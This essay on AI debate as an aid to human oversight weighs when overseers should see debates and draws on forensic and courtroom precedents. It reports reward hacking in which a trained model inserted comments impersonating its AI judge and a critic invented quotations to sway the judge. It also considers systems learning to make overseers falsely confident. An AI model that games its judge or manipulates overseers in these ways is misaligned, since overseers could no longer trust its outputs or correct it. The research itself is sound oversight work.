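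In their system, a model keeps its answer if it is sure. Otherwise, another copy challenges the answer, and if the model is still unsure, more copies join one at a time. On one mathematics test, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% with constant debate and 87.2% with selective debate, which used about a tenth as much text as constant debate. Selective debate raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on the same test only from 73.0% to 74.2%. Gemini got most of its improvement without debate, scoring 86.4% by answering seven times independently and taking the most common answer, but this used almost five times as much text as selective debate.

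Yoa and colleagues also prove that selective debate raises accuracy, provided some assumptions hold. Two of these are that an unsure model becomes more accurate when it sees a right answer from another copy, and that debating does no harm on average when no copy offers a right answer. An organisation therefore can't use the proof to determine whether debate will harm its own overseer's accuracy, because the proof assumes that debate on uncertain questions does no harm overall.

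Debate may be especially risky on questions the evaluator finds easy. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a mathematics problem on which more copies of a small Qwen model gave a wrong answer after debating than before. The researchers suspect that the model had often memorized the right answers, and that long, mistaken arguments then dominated the discussion. Wrong answers were longer than right ones on average, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

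Less evidence supports using people's confidence to decide who should see a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were less confident beforehand gained about four or five percentage points more from debate than confident people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Showing part of a debate

If an overseer records her verdict and confidence before each debate, the organisation can show her every debate but count her second verdict only where she was unsure at first. In the example of 1,000 cases, this gives the same 868 right answers as withholding the debates on cases where she was already sure.

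The record also helps the organisation interpret her changes of mind. Of the verdicts she changed after a debate, 77% would be corrections in cases where she had been unsure, but only 17% where she had been confident. If she abandons a confident verdict, a second person should look at the case before anyone acts on her new one.

A second option is to show her the proposed answers without any speeches, which was usually enough for the judges in Elasky and Nakasako's experiments.

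The overseer could also see one independent critique instead of a full debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. The second check matters even for a single critique. The judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% of a sample of its correct verdicts when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening statement. Its overall performance didn't suffer, but a judge that has stopped checking has little protection against a dishonest critic.

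In theory, an overseer could read even less. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. In one of their methods, the first debater writes out every step of a computation, and the second points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the computation has about a million steps, she needs to read at most 23 bits (yes-or-no items), 20 to find the step and three to check it.

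A judge who only checks individual steps would not have to hear the persuasive speeches. But the result behind this approach assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge never makes a mistake when checking a step. She can check a step of arithmetic, but a claim about whether a research plan is sensible may not break down into steps that she can check separately.

### Forensic examiners and judges

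Forensic scientists have long faced a version of this problem. In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The researchers told the examiners that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three said that the prints did not match, one said that he couldn't tell, and only one kept his original verdict.

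Five examiners are too few to estimate how common this is, and some might have changed their minds anyway. In a follow-up by Dror and Charlton, four of six examiners contradicted at least one of their earlier decisions, sometimes without any misleading information. But the examiners in the first study could see the prints and had the skill to compare them, so the false story gave them nothing useful.

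One remedy is sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down her conclusions before she sees the suspect's DNA profile. Otherwise, the profile might influence how she reads an unclear sample. Dror and colleagues later extended the idea to other kinds of comparison. Their version limits how far examiners can revise their first analysis and requires them to record any changes.

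The procedure delays information that the examiner will eventually need, such as the suspect's profile, while a case manager can withhold information she never needs, such as the suspect's confession. A debate is more like the profile, because it usually concerns the very question the overseer has to answer. Forensic practice is therefore a better precedent for delaying a debate until the overseer has recorded her own analysis than for withholding it.

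Courts go further and exclude some relevant evidence. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may do this if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. The rule resembles a comparison of correction and loss rates, although judges measure neither.

When there is no jury, the judge who excludes evidence often has to decide the case after seeing it. In 2005, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski published experiments on whether judges can disregard inadmissible evidence. Judges read about hypothetical cases, and some also read inadmissible information. Their decisions were influenced by settlement demands, confidential conversations with a lawyer and an alleged rape victim's sexual history, among other things, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves.

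The judges did better in two situations. They ignored a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer, and they weren't swayed by knowing what a search had found when they decided whether police had good enough grounds for it. Legal training and familiar rules may therefore help in some cases, but an organisation shouldn't rely on telling an overseer to disregard a debate. Someone else should decide whether the overseer sees it, or the organisation should rely on the verdict she recorded before seeing it.

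### What shielding costs

An overseer who is confidently wrong will stay wrong if nobody challenges her. In the example, the selective policy leaves all 35 of her confident mistakes in place. Debate would have corrected 14 of them, but it would also have turned 67 right answers into wrong ones. Suppose her confident mistakes are approvals of unsafe systems, and the new mistakes would all be rejections of safe ones. Debating the confident cases would then be worthwhile if approving an unsafe system did more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a safe one.

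An overseer's confident mistakes may also share a cause. If she has a false belief about a whole subject, she will feel sure of many wrong answers, and a policy of withholding debates when she is confident will withhold them where she needs them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people with false general beliefs more than doubled their accuracy after a debate, a gain they would have missed if the debate had been withheld.

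The organisation also needs to know the right answers to calculate any of these rates, but people most want help overseeing AI systems on questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. It can plant known mistakes, wait for the outcomes of some decisions or pay a large team of experts to settle a sample of cases. However, the cases it can settle are likely to be easier than the rest. On harder cases, the overseer's baseline will probably be lower, which favours showing her the debate, but she may also be worse at judging the arguments, which favours withholding it.

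AI developers and their systems could also exploit the policy. If confident verdicts get no further scrutiny, a system trained to win approval could learn to write answers that make overseers feel sure. The organisation can guard against this by sending a random sample of confident cases to a debate before a different judge. In the example, a 5% sample would contain 35 cases but on average fewer than two mistakes, so the organisation would need many batches to show that the overseer's confidence had become unreliable.

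Whoever decides which debates the overseer sees can hide a valid warning from her, deliberately or not. That is a reason to keep every debate on file, even those she doesn't see, so that someone can later check what she missed.

### Debate as training

A debate can be useful even if it doesn't improve the verdict on the current answer. AI developers can use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, so that a model learns to give answers that survive criticism.

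Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the rewards, and reward hacking means getting them by exploiting the judge's mistakes. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini model, which was not trained during the experiment, judged them. In the debate version, the first model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected a solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

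Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned tricks such as adding comments that impersonated the judge, and these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the model kept its gains. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The steadier accuracy may matter more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

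In one experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. The model's accuracy still held up better than without a critic, and better again when the model could reply to the criticism. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model's solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

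One possible explanation is that training depends on right solutions being rewarded more than wrong ones, not on how many verdicts are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and harsh criticism lowers these figures to 50% and 10%. If 80% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 58%. But the gap between the acceptance rates grows from 30 percentage points to 40, so training favors right answers more strongly. A developer might therefore use this debate for training but should withhold it from an overseer who needs a verdict.

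The critic can still overwhelm the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors in detail. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on subjective questions.

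It isn't clear how much the critic needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and favouring those that the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this selected solutions that were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed that effect, and also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that critics that did not learn alongside the model were no better than having no critic. Arcadia's selection was much milder than full training, and its main test covered only 28 questions, so a learning critic may become important only once the model is better at misleading the judge.

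An organisation can therefore use debate in training and still withhold debates from the people who approve individual decisions. The two practices conflict only if the same people provide the training rewards, because they would then have to judge the debates.

### Allowing for the overseer's mistakes

A different approach is to design debates that reach the right result even when the overseer makes some mistakes. Geoffrey Irving proposed such a design in a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute. It assumes that the overseer is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

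One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. The overseer answers smaller questions on which the argument depends, and Bob may change up to a share ε of the overseer's answers to anything he likes. If ε is 5% and the argument involves 100 questions, he can change five answers. Alice loses if her case depends on any single answer, because Bob will change it, so she can win only if her case would hold up whichever five he chose. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that tolerates this many errors.

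The choice of questions used to measure ε matters a lot. An overseer may be right on 99% of the questions she normally meets, but debaters could steer the argument toward strange ones that she usually gets wrong. If ε is a share of all the questions anyone might ask, Bob may have too much power. A commenter on the post pointed out that he could then change every answer relevant to the topic, because any one topic covers only a tiny share of all possible questions.

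The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. A reply suggested comparing the overseer's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. It also suggested raising ε until the debates stopped producing useful results, then lowering it slightly, but acknowledged that this would set ε by what is practical rather than safe.

Irving's proposal also assumes that the overseer's error rate is fixed before the debate. If the debaters can talk her out of right answers, an ε measured while she works alone will be too low, and Bob won't be able to change enough answers to expose every weak argument. The organisation would have to measure her errors after she has heard the debaters, on questions like the ones they choose to ask her.
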